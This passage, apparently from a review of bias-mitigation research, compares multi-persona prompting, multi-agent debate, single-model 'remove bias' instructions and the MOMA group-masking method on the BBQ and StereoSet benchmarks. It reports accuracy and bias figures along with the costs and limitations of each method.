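Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Persona Thinking for Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models*, had a single model argue from three points of view. For a question about a grandfather and his grandson, for example, the model answers once as each of them and once as a neutral member of the public. Each persona reads all three answers and revises its own over three rounds. The model then drops the personas, reviews the answers and gives a final one.

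The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on BBQ. For ambiguous questions, bias is the usual BBQ score. For answerable questions, it is the percentage-point difference in accuracy between questions whose right answer fits the stereotype and those whose right answer contradicts it.

| Method | Accuracy: ambiguous | Accuracy: answerable | Bias: ambiguous | Bias: answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
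| One answer | 60.1% | 90.0% | 7.8 | 7.1 |
| Vote over several answers | 62.9% | 92.0% | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| One model, then told to remove bias | 83.2% | 81.0% | 3.7 | 10.2 |
| Debate between three copies | 83.3% | 83.0% | 3.4 | 11.8 |
| Three personas | 90.5% | 87.6% | 2.8 | 8.8 |

The debate did far better than a single answer, but most of its benefit doesn't require a second agent. The debate's prompt for each revision asked for a response "without any social bias". A single model that gave an answer and was then told "Remove bias from your answer" did almost as well with only two calls. Adding the same instruction to the original question raised accuracy on ambiguous questions only from 60.1% to 62.2%, so the instruction helped much more once the model had an answer to revise.

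Like the instruction that Ramineni and colleagues tested, both methods made the model less accurate on answerable questions, especially when the right answer contradicted the stereotype. On a smaller set of BBQ questions, debate lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on the answerable ones from 64.2% to 41.2%.

The personas do add something, because the debate scored lower on bias with the same number of rounds and the same revision prompt. But each persona's prompt also included instructions to avoid unfair bias and to rebut any statement that was biased against its role. Without the neutral persona, average accuracy fell from 89.0% to 77.8%, and average bias rose from 5.6 to 7.5 points, about the same as for a single answer. The two opposing personas alone had little effect on bias, which fits Nguyen and colleagues' poor results when agents played the groups in the question.

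On StereoSet, where "unknown" was again the right answer, the same Llama model's accuracy was 23.8% with one answer, 27.1% with debate, 46.6% when the model was told to remove bias, and 60.7% with personas. The advantage of personas over the single instruction was much smaller for Qwen2.5-7B (73.1% against 70.2%).

Chen, Luo and colleagues also took a vote over five complete runs of the persona method. Average accuracy on BBQ rose from 89.0% to 92.3%, but bias fell only from 5.6 to 5.5 points, much as with the plain vote in the BiasTrace experiment. The method also requires knowing which two groups to represent. Every BBQ question comes with that information, but an ordinary user's request usually doesn't.

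### Hiding the group from the model

*Mitigating Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes MOMA, a method that uses several agents without having them discuss the question. One agent replaces words for social groups with symbols, so a question about a cashier and a lawyer becomes a question about X and Y. In one variant, a second agent restores the groups and adds positive adjectives chosen to offset stereotypes, such as "knowledgeable" for the cashier. A separate agent then answers the altered question without any instruction about bias.

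On BBQ, MOMA lowered bias scores by up to 87.7% and accuracy by at most 6.8%, while ordinary debate slightly increased bias. On StereoSet's fill-in-the-blank questions, which had no "unknown" option in this experiment, hiding the groups lowered GPT-3.5's share of stereotyped choices from 70.1% to 51.3%, where 50% is ideal. Debate lowered it only to 68.1%, and raised Llama 3 8B's share from 64.5% to 69.2%. A model has little basis for stereotyping when the groups are hidden, so changing the question probably explains MOMA's success better than using several agents does.

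Xu and colleagues argue for separate agents because instructions to a single model can reduce its accuracy. When they tried five anti-bias prompts on BBQ with Llama 3 8B, the bias score fell by 64.6% on average, but accuracy on answerable questions also fell by 37.2%. One prompt lowered the average accuracy by leaving the model with an accuracy of only 4.2%. Another prompt lowered GPT-3.5's bias score by 20.7% and raised its accuracy by 4.7%. How good a single prompted model looks as an alternative to separate agents therefore depends on the prompt.

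MOMA cost 5.5 times as much as one answer with step-by-step reasoning, while a minimal debate cost 12.9 times as much. But hiding the group only suits questions whose answer should not depend on it. For example, it may be impossible to tell which of two patients needs a pregnancy test without knowing their sex.
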